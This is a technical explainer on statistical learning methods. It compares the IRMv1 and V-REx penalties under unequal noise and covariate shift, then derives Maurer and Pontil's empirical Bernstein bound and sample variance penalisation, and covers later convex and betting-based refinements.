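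Lai and Wang's theorem assumes a measure on the set of environments, finite averages, and an environment that affects the risk only through the classifier. The last condition is strong and does not naturally cover an environment whose labels are just noisier, since noise raises the risk of every classifier without changing which one is best. V-REx does not need this condition. Lai and Wang describe V-REx as a variant of their model because variance also measures how much a function deviates, but this analogy does not make the IRMv1 penalty a variance of risk.

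They also propose replacing the mean squared slope with the square of the mean absolute slope, $(\mathbb{E}|g|)^2$. This subtracts the variance of $|g|$ from the penalty, by the identity above. Slopes of 0 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.005 under IRMv1 and 0.0025 under the new version, while slopes of $-0.07$ and $0.07$ have the same penalty under both. Each penalty is zero only when every slope is zero.

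Lai and Wang tested the new version on predicting house prices, training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on later ones. Over ten runs, its mean squared error was 0.442, compared with 0.817 for IRM, but it only matched ERM, which scored 0.441. On recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 82.5% for IRM and 64.0% for ERM.

Lai and Wang also prove that a fixed $\lambda$ cannot in general make their objective equal the worst-case risk, so $\lambda$ has to vary with the features. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) therefore treat the penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier. Training increases this weight while adjusting the model to reduce its risk. They report better results than the earlier version in most of their experiments.

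### Unequal noise

The two penalties give different results when one environment is noisier. Let $y=x+\text{noise}$ in both environments, with no spurious feature. The model predicts $bx$, the correct value of $b$ is 1, and the loss is again $\tfrac12(y-bx)^2$. The mean squared input is 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the noise variance is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

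| Prediction | Slopes | Risks | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$ (correct) | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| $b=0$ (ignores $x$) | 0, 0 | 1.25, 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $b=2$ (doubles $x$) | 4, 2 | 1.25, 1.25 | 10 | 0 |

IRMv1 does not penalise the correct predictor. It does not penalise $b=0$ either, because rescaling a prediction of zero changes nothing, but the mean risk rules out $b=0$. V-REx penalises the correct predictor but not the two useless ones.

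Its solution follows from writing $u=(1-b)^2$. The mean risk is $0.5+0.75u$ and the variance of the risks is $(1-u)^2/16$, so V-REx minimises

$$0.5+0.75\,u+\frac{\lambda}{16}(1-u)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $u=0$, the correct predictor, up to $\lambda=6$. For larger $\lambda$, the minimum is at $(1-b)^2=1-6/\lambda$. At $\lambda=12$ this gives $b=0.29$ or $b=1.71$, and the mean risk rises from 0.5 to 0.875. As $\lambda$ grows, $b$ tends to 0 or 2.

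The threshold follows from the gradient weights. At $b=1$ the clean environment has weight $1-\lambda/2$ and the noisy one $1+\lambda/2$. Moving $b$ away from 1 raises the risk twice as much in the clean environment, because its mean squared input is twice as large. The weighted sum of the two increases is therefore proportional to $2(1-\lambda/2)+(1+\lambda/2)=3-\lambda/2$, which is negative when $\lambda>6$. Above that threshold, moving $b$ away from 1 lowers the V-REx objective even though it makes predictions worse.

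Unequal noise does not always have this effect. If we swap the two noise variances, the risks at $b=1$ are 0.75 and 0.25, and their variance is still 0.0625. But moving $b$ away from 1 now widens the difference between the risks, so V-REx keeps the correct predictor at every $\lambda$. V-REx moves away from the correct predictor only if it can reduce the difference by raising the risk more in the cleaner environment than in the noisier one.

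When a spurious feature is available, V-REx has another way to equalise the risks. Krueger and colleagues analyse a linear model in which $x_1$ causes $y$ and $y$ causes $x_2$. If only the noise in $y$ varies between environments, a predictor has equal risks only if that noise cancels out of its error. This requires predicting $y$ from $x_2$ alone, so V-REx selects the effect of $y$ instead of its cause. In one of their simulations with this kind of noise, the mean squared error of the learned weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in $x_2$ varied instead, both methods recovered nearly the right weights.

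According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), IRM assumes that the label's conditional mean given the features is invariant, and V-REx assumes that the conditional variance is invariant too. In regression, noise can change the variance without changing the mean.

This advantage of IRM mostly disappears in classification. The mean of a yes-or-no label determines its variance, so random label flips change both. If the flip probability in Colored MNIST were 0.25 in one environment and 0.10 in the other, shape would agree with the label 75% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. IRM with cross-entropy would then reject shape for the same reason it rejects colour.

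### Covariate shift

V-REx's sensitivity to risk can also be useful under covariate shift, where $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ is the same in every environment. If the model can represent $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, that predictor is optimal in every environment, so its slope is zero in each. It also minimises the mean risk, so IRM and ERM have the same solution. The V-REx penalty can still be positive, because an environment with a larger share of difficult inputs has a higher risk.

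In the earlier example with inputs A and B, always answering A is the best policy in both training environments. That satisfies IRM's condition, so IRM leaves the policy unchanged, while V-REx changes it to the mixture of answers that equalises the risks.

Krueger and his co-authors expect V-REx to help most when a model has limited capacity or little data. Such a model may fit common inputs well and rare ones badly, and V-REx pushes it to improve on whichever inputs raise the risk in one environment.

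IRM can also respond to covariate shift if the model is too simple. Suppose that $y=x^2$, that $x$ is either 1 or 2, and that the prediction is $bx$. The best $b$ is 1.5 if 20% of the inputs are 2s, but 1.94 if 80% are. IRM would therefore reject $x$, although $x$ determines $y$ completely. Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example and recommend reducing the penalty for low-capacity models.

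Krueger and colleagues also tested both methods under covariate shift on Colored MNIST by changing the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training environments, while keeping colour spurious. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three versions. They then tried 340 random settings of each method at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, no IRM setting beat chance, while 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of V-REx settings did in the three versions. This supports the claim that V-REx works better under covariate shift, although most of its settings also failed to beat chance at strong imbalance.

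### Subtracting a baseline from each risk

One possible remedy for unequal noise is to penalise the variance of $R_e-r_e$, where the baseline $r_e$ is the part of the risk due to noise. The penalty would then depend only on differences in risk caused by poor fit.

Finding $r_e$ is difficult. Krueger and his co-authors tried the label's variance in each environment, a baseline from earlier work on robust regression, and report that it "did not work". In the simulation above, subtracting this variance reduced the error on the non-causal weights from 19.2 to 1.04, but raised the error on the causal weights from 0.04 to 0.77. It also worsened results where V-REx had done well without it. The label's variance is a poor measure of noise because it includes the part that the inputs explain. In the noise example it is 2.5 in both environments, so subtracting it leaves the difference between their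 risks unchanged.

A better baseline to subtract from each environment's risk is the lowest risk that any predictor can achieve there. The difference is called the *excess risk*, or regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) applies this to group DRO, minimising the worst excess risk instead of the worst risk. In the paper's example with one noiseless and one noisy distribution, ordinary DRO concentrates on the noisy one and has a worst excess risk of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the new objective. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the subtraction as removing each distribution's intrinsic difficulty.

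The lowest achievable risk is usually unknown, but a model's gradients can give an estimate of the excess. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, do this to balance several tasks when some have noisy labels. Methods that give more weight to tasks with high losses spend too much effort on the noisy tasks, whose losses can't fall much further. He and his co-authors approximate the loss of each task near the current parameters by a quadratic. If $g$ is its gradient and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, the excess risk is roughly

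$$\tfrac12\,g^\top H^{-1}g .$$

They replace $H$ with a diagonal matrix built from past gradients, which takes much less computation, and increase the weight of tasks with a large estimated excess.

This formula also shows how IRMv1 deals with noise. For squared loss, rescaling could lower an environment's risk by exactly $g_e^2/(2h_e)$, where $h_e$ is the second derivative of the risk in the dummy scale. The IRMv1 penalty is this excess risk without the division by curvature, so its baseline for each environment is the risk at that environment's own best scale.

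Using excess risks in V-REx solves the noise example. The lowest achievable risks are 0.25 and 0.75, so at $b=1$ both excess risks are zero and so is the penalty. In the colour example, however, the same change makes V-REx fail, because subtracting the lowest achievable risks removes the difference that V-REx uses to detect the spurious feature. Those risks are 0.18 and 0.32, since each environment's best predictor uses colour to a different extent. At $b=0.7$ both excess risks are 0.005, so their variance is zero and the penalty does not discourage the use of colour. At $b=0$, where the model correctly ignores colour, the excess risks are 0.32 and 0.18, so the penalty is 0.0049.

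He and colleagues don't face this problem, because each of their tasks is tested on its own kind of data, so the task's own optimum is the right baseline. When the test environment is new, the right baseline is the risk of the best *invariant* predictor in each environment. In the colour example this is 0.5 in both environments, so using it doesn't change V-REx. In the noise example it is 0.25 and 0.75. But computing this baseline requires knowing which features are invariant, and the penalty was meant to identify those features.

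## What did Maurer and Pontil prove about the variance of losses?

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that a predictor's empirical risk is a more precise estimate of its true risk when its losses vary little between individual examples. The training and test examples come from the same distribution, so the result concerns only the sampling gap. V-REx instead penalises differences between the average losses of whole environments.

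### Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities

Suppose we fix a predictor $f$ before seeing any data and then measure its loss on $n$ independent examples, with every loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.039, so if the predictor made errors on 10% of the sample, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 13.9%.

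The allowance of 0.039 is the same for every predictor, so it is larger than necessary when a predictor's losses vary little. If a predictor's loss is always 0.3, one example is enough to determine its risk. If its loss is 1 on 30% of examples and 0 on the rest, the average of a small sample can be far from 0.3.

Bennett's inequality takes account of this difference. If $\sigma^2$ is the true variance of the losses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

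$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} .$$

The first term is $2\sigma$ times Hoeffding's allowance. The standard deviation of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2, so this term is never larger than Hoeffding's and can be much smaller. The second term falls as $1/n$, and it is all that remains if the loss never varies. (This form is usually called Bernstein's inequality, hence the name "empirical Bernstein". As *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) explains, Bennett's original inequality is sharper, but nobody can solve it for the width of the interval in closed form.)

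The trouble is that $\sigma^2$ is as unknown as the risk itself.

### Replacing the true variance with an estimate

Maurer and Pontil replace $\sigma^2$ with the sample variance of the losses,

$$\hat V(f)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i-\hat R(f)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V(f)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

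We can compute every term on the right-hand side of the bound from the sample. Audibert and colleagues had already found a similar bound with a slightly worse constant.

The proof first shows that the sample standard deviation is unlikely to be far below the true one. Changing a single loss can lower $n\hat V$ by at most 1. The squares of these possible reductions, added up over all the examples, come to at most $n/(n-1)$ times $n\hat V$ itself. An earlier theorem of Maurer's shows that any quantity with these two properties stays close to its mean. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

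$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\hat V}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

The second step combines this with Bennett's inequality. Each of the two statements may fail with probability $\delta/2$, so both hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. (This is a *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities.) Writing $L=\ln(2/\delta)$ and substituting the bound on $\sigma$ gives

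$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}+\frac{L}{3n} .$$

The last two terms add up to at most $\tfrac73 L/(n-1)$, which explains the constant 7/3. Most of that constant arises because the variance is unknown and has to be estimated.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets an easier proof as an exercise. It splits the sample into pairs, estimates the variance from the squared difference within each pair, and applies Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting bound has an extra term of order $n^{-3/4}$. With 1,000 examples and a variance of 0.01, the allowance is 0.031 instead of 0.017, so the more delicate argument about the standard deviation is worthwhile.

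The table compares the allowances for $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$. For Bennett's row, we assume that we know the true variance, and for the last row, we assume that the sample variance has the same value.

| Bound | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Bennett | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.017 | 0.052 |

The new bound is less than half of Hoeffding's at the low variance and a third larger at the maximum variance. The two bounds are equal at this sample size when the sample variance is about 0.12. With fewer than 52 examples, Hoeffding's bound is smaller even if the sample variance is zero.

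For the 0–1 loss, the variance adds no information to the error rate, because a predictor with error rate $R$ has variance $R(1-R)$. For example, a variance below 0.12 means an error rate below about 14% or above about 86%. Seldin's textbook gives a bound for this case that uses only the error rate. With 10 errors in 1,000 examples, its allowance is 0.014, compared with 0.017 for Maurer and Pontil's bound. Their bound is more useful for losses that take intermediate values, where two predictors can have the same risk but very different variances.

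### Why choosing a predictor requires a stronger bound

So far we have assumed that $f$ was fixed before we saw the data, but in training we use the data to choose $f$. If we have 500 candidates and a 95% bound for each, as many as 25 of the bounds may fail on average. They fail for predictors whose losses on this sample are misleadingly low, and training selects predictors with low losses.

Seldin gives an extreme example in which a model predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are $2n$ students, the training sample has $n$ students, and the model may use any rule. Some rule fits the whole sample, but it can only guess for the other students, who are at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Its training losses are all zero, so their sample variance is also zero. If we wrongly applied the bound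 for a single predictor with $n=1000$, we would conclude that the error is below 0.9%.

A *uniform* bound avoids this by holding for all candidates at once, and therefore for whichever one we choose. For a finite set $\mathcal F$ of predictors, Maurer and Pontil allow each bound to fail with probability $\delta/|\mathcal F|$ and take a union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ then satisfies

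$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V(f)\,L_{\mathcal F}}{n}}+\frac{7L_{\mathcal F}}{3(n-1)},\qquad\text{where } L_{\mathcal F}=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta} .$$

The allowance depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. With 1,000 examples, going from one candidate to 500 raises the allowance at variance 0.01 from 0.017 to 0.037, and Hoeffding's from 0.039 to 0.068. For the $2^{2000}$ rules about birthdays, the allowance is about 3.2, so the bound is true but useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

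Researchers still use the finite version. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) applies it to a grid of values of a parameter that controls how cautious a trained model's predictions are.

Neural networks and linear models have continuous parameters, so $\mathcal F$ is infinite. Maurer and Pontil handle this by counting how many predictors differ noticeably on a finite sample. Take any $2n$ inputs, list the losses of each predictor on them, and treat two lists as the same if they differ by less than about $1/n$ everywhere. Let $\mathcal M(n)$ be ten times the largest number of distinct lists that can arise. For $n\ge16$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

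$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat V(f)\,K}{n}}+\frac{15K}{n-1},\qquad\text{where } K=\ln\frac{\mathcal M(n)}{\delta} .$$

This bound is informative for large $n$ if $\ln\mathcal M(n)$ grows much more slowly than $n$, as it does for several standard classes, including bounded linear predictors built from Gaussian kernels. Even if $\mathcal F$ contains a single predictor, though, the last term is 0.08 at $n=1000$, about nine times its value in the original theorem. Because the constants are so large, the result is more useful for showing how fast the gap shrinks than for certifying a particular model.

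### Sample variance penalisation

If a uniform bound holds for every predictor, one natural strategy is to choose the predictor with the lowest bound. The final term is the same for all of them, so only the empirical risk and the standard deviation matter. This gives *sample variance penalisation* (SVP), which minimises

$$\hat R(f)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat V(f)}{n}} .$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ERM. For a finite set of predictors, the bound gives $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}$, which is about 4.5 for 500 predictors and $\delta=0.05$. In practice, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune.

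The penalty matters less as the sample grows. If one predictor has an empirical risk of 0.20 and its losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, while another has an empirical risk of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.3, SVP with $\lambda=2.5$ selects the first for samples of fewer than 2,500 examples and the second for larger ones, assuming these figures stay the same.

When two predictors with equal empirical risk are among many that look good, the more variable one is more likely to be there by luck, because chance affects its empirical risk more. Without this selection effect, it isn't obvious why we should reject the more variable predictor, since, as Maurer and Pontil point out, its empirical risk may be too high just as easily as too low.

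Their theorem on excess risk makes this precise. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor that SVP chooses with $\lambda=\sqrt{18\ln(3\mathcal M(n)/\delta)}$, and let $f^*$ be any fixed predictor in $\mathcal F$, such as the one with the lowest true risk. If $\sigma^2(f^*)$ is the true variance of its losses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le\sqrt{\frac{32\,\sigma^2(f^*)\ln(3\mathcal M(n)/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{22\ln(3\mathcal M(n)/\delta)}{n-1} .$$

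The proof has three steps:

1. The uniform bound limits the true risk of $\hat f$ by its SVP objective plus a small term.
2. SVP chose $\hat f$ because it has the lowest objective, so the objective of $f^*$ is at least as large and can take its place.
3. The data played no part in choosing $f^*$, so Bennett's inequality and the bound on the standard deviation can replace its empirical risk and sample variance with the true values.

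The variance in the result is therefore that of the best predictor, not of the one SVP chose. If the best predictor's loss never varies, the first term vanishes and the excess risk falls as $1/n$, apart from any growth in $\ln\mathcal M(n)$. The theorem does not require the loss or the set of predictors to be convex. But it gives only an upper bound on SVP's excess risk, so it can't show on its own that SVP does better than ERM.

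### A constant loss against a coin flip

Maurer and Pontil show a difference between the two methods using a choice between two predictors. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second has a loss of 1 with probability $1/2+\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is higher by $\epsilon$. For example, two forecasters could predict yes-or-no events and be scored by absolute error, where one always answers "50%" and the other answers "yes" or "no" and is wrong slightly more than half the time.

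ERM chooses the coin flip whenever its average loss on the sample is below 1/2. This average has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so if $\epsilon$ is of that order, ERM makes the wrong choice with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows. For $n=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the probability is about 10%.

SVP adds a penalty of about $\lambda/(2\sqrt n)$ to the coin flip and nothing to the constant. It wrongly chooses the coin flip only if the coin flip's average falls below 1/2 by more than the penalty. With $\lambda=2.5$ and the same $n$ and $\epsilon$, the probability of this is less than 1 in 10,000.

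Maurer and Pontil prove that for every $n\ge\epsilon^{-2}$, ERM has an excess risk of $\epsilon$ with probability at least $\delta=e^{-8n\epsilon^2}$. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{8n}} ,$$

so no guarantee for ERM that covers all values of $\epsilon$ can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. SVP's guarantee shrinks as $1/n$, because the best predictor has zero variance.

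The comparison of rates depends on letting $\epsilon$ shrink as $n$ grows. For any fixed $\epsilon$, the probability that ERM chooses wrongly falls exponentially with $n$. The loss from a wrong choice is also small. At $n=1000$, ERM's average excess risk is highest when $\epsilon$ is about 0.012, where it is about 0.003.

### The simulation

Maurer and Pontil also ran a simulation with 500 predictors. The loss of predictor $k$ was $a_k-b_k$ or $a_k+b_k$ with equal probability, so its risk was $a_k$ and its standard deviation was $b_k$. They drew each $a_k$ uniformly between 1/4 and 3/4 and each $b_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1/4. They compared ERM with SVP at $\lambda=2.5$ on samples of 10 to 500 examples, and averaged the results over 10,000 randomly generated distributions.

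Sample variance penalisation (SVP) had a consistently lower excess risk than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that the advantage was small compared with the risk of the best predictors, which was about 1/4.

The set-up suits SVP, although better predictors in it are not less variable than worse ones. On average, about ten of the 500 predictors have a risk within 0.01 of the minimum possible, and their standard deviations range widely. SVP can usually find one that is nearly optimal and has a fairly low standard deviation, so its sample average estimates its risk well. The simulation also has no inputs, labels or parameters to fit, and tests on real data came later.

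### When SVP does worse

SVP does worse than ERM if the better predictors have more variable losses. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge this, but call the situation "somewhat unnatural". It arises in their example if the coin flip's mean is changed slightly, to $1/2-\epsilon$. The coin flip is then the better predictor, but SVP still penalises its variance. With $n=1000$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\lambda=2.5$, ERM correctly chooses the coin flip about 89% of the time and SVP about 11%. SVP needs roughly 3,900 examples to choose correctly more than half the time.

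Maurer and Pontil recommend SVP when even the best predictors have substantial risk but some of them have very small variance. They expect this combination to be common when noise comes from many independent sources, since the total noise then varies little from one example to the next. If the lowest risk is near zero, ERM does just as well.

This case cannot occur with the 0–1 loss, because a risk of 0.25 implies a variance of 0.19. For error rates below one half, the variance rises with the error rate, so the penalty and the empirical risk rank predictors in the same order. SVP and ERM therefore choose the same classifier if at least one candidate is right half the time or more and $\lambda$ is well below $\sqrt n$. Any benefit in classification has to come from a graded loss, such as cross-entropy.

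SVP can also be harder to optimise than ERM. The ERM objective is often convex, which means that any local minimum is a global one. Adding the standard deviation can make the objective non-convex, because raising a low loss towards the average reduces the penalty. Suppose two examples have labels 0 and 1, the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for both, and the loss is absolute error. As $\theta$ goes from 1/2 to 1, the mean loss stays at 1/2 while the two losses move apart, so the SVP objective rises with slope $\lambda$. Beyond 1, the difference between the losses is constant and the mean rises with slope 1. If $\lambda>1$, the slope therefore drops at $\theta=1$, so the objective is not convex. Maurer and Pontil called finding an efficient implementation perhaps the most pressing open issue, and other researchers later developed convex versions.

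### Tighter versions of the inequality

Statisticians have since improved the inequality considerably, mostly to get confidence intervals for a mean. One small improvement, which Seldin credits to Gao and Zhou, replaces $n-1$ with $n$ in the last term when $n\ge5$.

A larger improvement concerns the leading term. For a two-sided interval with error probability $\delta$, the half-width of Maurer and Pontil's interval approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)/n}$ as $n$ grows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, reduce the 4 to a 2, which matches Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. At 95% confidence, this lowers the half-width from $2.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $2.72\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, say that the original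 proof can reach the same limit if the error probability is split unevenly between the mean and the variance. They add that Maurer and Pontil's interval was still much wider in experiments.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct their best intervals from imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the data at odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. If the candidate is the true mean, the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the interval excludes every candidate for which the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) proved in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that such an interval has a smaller limiting width than the existing empirical Bernstein intervals.

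The natural target is the 95% interval from the central limit theorem, which has a half-width of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ but only approximate coverage in finite samples. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, reach this width in the limit while keeping a guarantee at every sample size. Their method bets against each candidate mean, and the bets follow the probability, updated as data arrive, that an ideal test for normally distributed data would end by rejecting that candidate. For 99% intervals with a million observations, the non-randomised version came within 0.81% of the target width on all nine distributions tested.

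These improvements reduce the constant in front of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. They would justify a smaller $\lambda$ in SVP, but the penalty would still be a standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. They hold only for a single fixed predictor, so choosing among many would require a bound that holds for all of them simultaneously.

Maurer and Pontil's bound holds for a sample size chosen in advance, but Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, even if the mean drifts over time.

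The requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1 is more restrictive in machine learning, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, replace this requirement with a known limit on how heavy the tails are, such as a bound on any absolute central moment of order greater than two. In their experiments with 1,000 observations, their interval was about 0.77 times as wide as the standard one when the true standard deviation was half the assumed limit, and about 0.63 times as wide when it was a quarter. The user must still supply the limit, which can't be determined from the sample because a rare, very large loss may not have occurred yet.

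## Does penalising the variance of individual losses improve ordinary generalisation?

Maurer and Pontil's bound on a predictor's true risk includes the variance of its losses. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller sampling gap, so we need separate evidence that trained models with more variable losses have larger gaps. We also need evidence that penalising the variance in training lowers test risk, because test risk can stay the same or rise even when the gap shrinks. To isolate the sampling gap, we consider one task, with training and test examples from the same distribution.

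### A convex version of the penalty

Sample variance penalisation (SVP) can turn a convex objective into a non-convex one. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, avoid this by minimising a worst-case average. ERM gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$. Their objective uses whichever nearby weights $p_i$ make the average loss highest:

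$$R_\rho(f)=\max_p\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad \tfrac12\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le\rho .$$

The user chooses $\rho$, and $\rho=0$ gives ERM. If $s^2$ is the variance of the $n$ losses and $M$ the width of the range in which losses can fall, then

$$R_\rho(f)=\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,s^2}{n}}-\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le\varepsilon\le\frac{2M\rho}{n}.$$

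Apart from the remainder $\varepsilon$, this is the SVP objective with $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}$ (and a variance that divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$).

The standard deviation appears because the best way to raise the average, for a given total change in the weights, is to change each weight in proportion to how far its loss is from the mean. This gives

$$np_i=1+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\frac{\ell_i-\hat R(f)}{s}.$$

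If none of these weights is negative, they satisfy all the constraints and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Suppose 10 of 100 examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With $\rho=2$, each high-loss example counts 1.6 times and each of the others 0.93 times. The weighted average is 0.16, which equals $0.1+0.2\times0.3$.

SVP's gradient uses the same weights, except that they can be negative, as they can for low-risk environments in V-REx. A negative multiple of a convex loss is concave, which is how SVP loses convexity. Duchi and Namkoong's weights can't be negative, so if the losses are convex, every weighted average of them is too, and so is the maximum of those averages. In the earlier example with labels 0 and 1 and a single prediction $\theta$, SVP's slope could drop from $\lambda$ to 1 at $\theta=1$. The slope of Duchi and Namkoong's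 objective is never above 1 before $\theta=1$, because no example can have a weight above 1.

Duchi and Namkoong prove a guarantee on excess risk like Maurer and Pontil's. They also construct a problem where ERM does worse than their method. The task is to estimate the median of data that are 0 with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and otherwise equally likely to be $-1$ or 1, where $n$ is the number of examples. With at least 20 examples, ERM has an excess risk of at least $1/\sqrt n$ in at least 8.8% of samples. The guarantee for their method is $45\ln n/n$, which is lower than $1/\sqrt n$ only above about 330,000 examples.

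The theory also suggests that the penalty will not help in many ordinary problems. If the risk is smooth and has a single, well-defined minimum, then for large $n$ the penalty's leading-order effect is to add a term proportional to $\rho/n$ to ERM's average excess risk. This term is never negative, and it is zero in linear regression with the correct model and normally distributed noise.

### Lower test error with a larger gap

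Duchi and Namkoong first tested their method on simulated data where the best predictor's loss has no variance. With 100 examples and a moderate noise level, the mean excess risk was 0.042 for ERM and 0.008 for their method. They acknowledge that this set-up favours it.

Their first real dataset has 6,590 short protein sequences, 1,360 of which are cut by an HIV enzyme. The task is to predict which ones it cuts. They trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, averaging over 50 random splits. All the classifiers in the table had the same limit on the size of their weights. The gap is the test value minus the training value.

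| $\rho$ | Logistic loss, training | Test | Gap | Error, training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.1587 | 0.1706 | 0.0119 | 5.52% | 6.39% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.1623 | 0.1763 | 0.0140 | 4.99% | 5.92% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.1777 | 0.1944 | 0.0167 | 4.50% | 5.92% | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.2830 | 0.3031 | 0.0201 | 2.39% | 5.67% | 3.28 |

The strongest penalty lowered test error by 0.72 percentage points, or about five fewer errors on the 659 test sequences in each split. It did so by fitting the training set better, and because training error fell more than test error, the gap between them nearly quadrupled. The logistic loss, whose variance the method penalises, rose on both the training and test sets, and its gap also widened. Most of the gain in accuracy was on the rarer class, where test error fell from 18.8% to 14.7%.

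Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why error fell while logistic loss rose. One likely reason is that the penalty gives more weight to misclassified examples and makes the model less confident about the others. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the inputs in a group, and 90% of them have label 1. ERM predicts label 1 with probability 0.9. The penalty gives extra weight to the other 10%, which lowers the best probability to $0.9-0.3\sqrt{2\rho/n}$, with a minimum of 0.5. If $\sqrt{2\rho/n}=0.2$, the probability is 0.84. The expected logistic loss rises from 0.325 to 0.340, but the model still predicts label 1, so its error rate on the group doesn't change.

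The bound does not explain the gain in accuracy either. At $\rho=10{,}000$, which is larger than the number of training examples, the remainder $\varepsilon$ could be as large as the whole range of the loss, so the theorem no longer shows that the objective is close to SVP.

On the second dataset, about 800,000 Reuters news articles in four overlapping categories, ERM had almost no generalisation gap. Duchi and Namkoong trained on a tenth of the articles and tested on the rest. ERM's recall for the Economics category was 67.5% on the training set and 67.6% on the test set. With $\rho=100{,}000$, both figures rose to 76.8%, while test precision for Economics fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Over all four categories, test recall rose from 91.0% to 93.4% and test precision from 92.7% to 94.2%. Average logistic loss rose again. Since the sampling gap was already negligible, the penalty helped by acting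 as a different training loss that gives more weight to a rare category.

### Learning from logged decisions

The penalty has a stronger justification when a system learns from logs of another system's decisions. An advertising log, for example, records which advertisement a user saw and whether they clicked, but not what would have happened with a different one. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use such logs to train a new policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

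Let $\delta_i$ be the loss from logged action $y_i$ on input $x_i$, and $p_i$ the probability with which the old policy chose that action. The standard estimate of the risk of a new policy $h$ is

$$\hat R(h)=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{h(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

The ratio, called an importance weight, corrects for how often the old policy chose each action. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes chose every action the new one might choose, but its variance can be very large.

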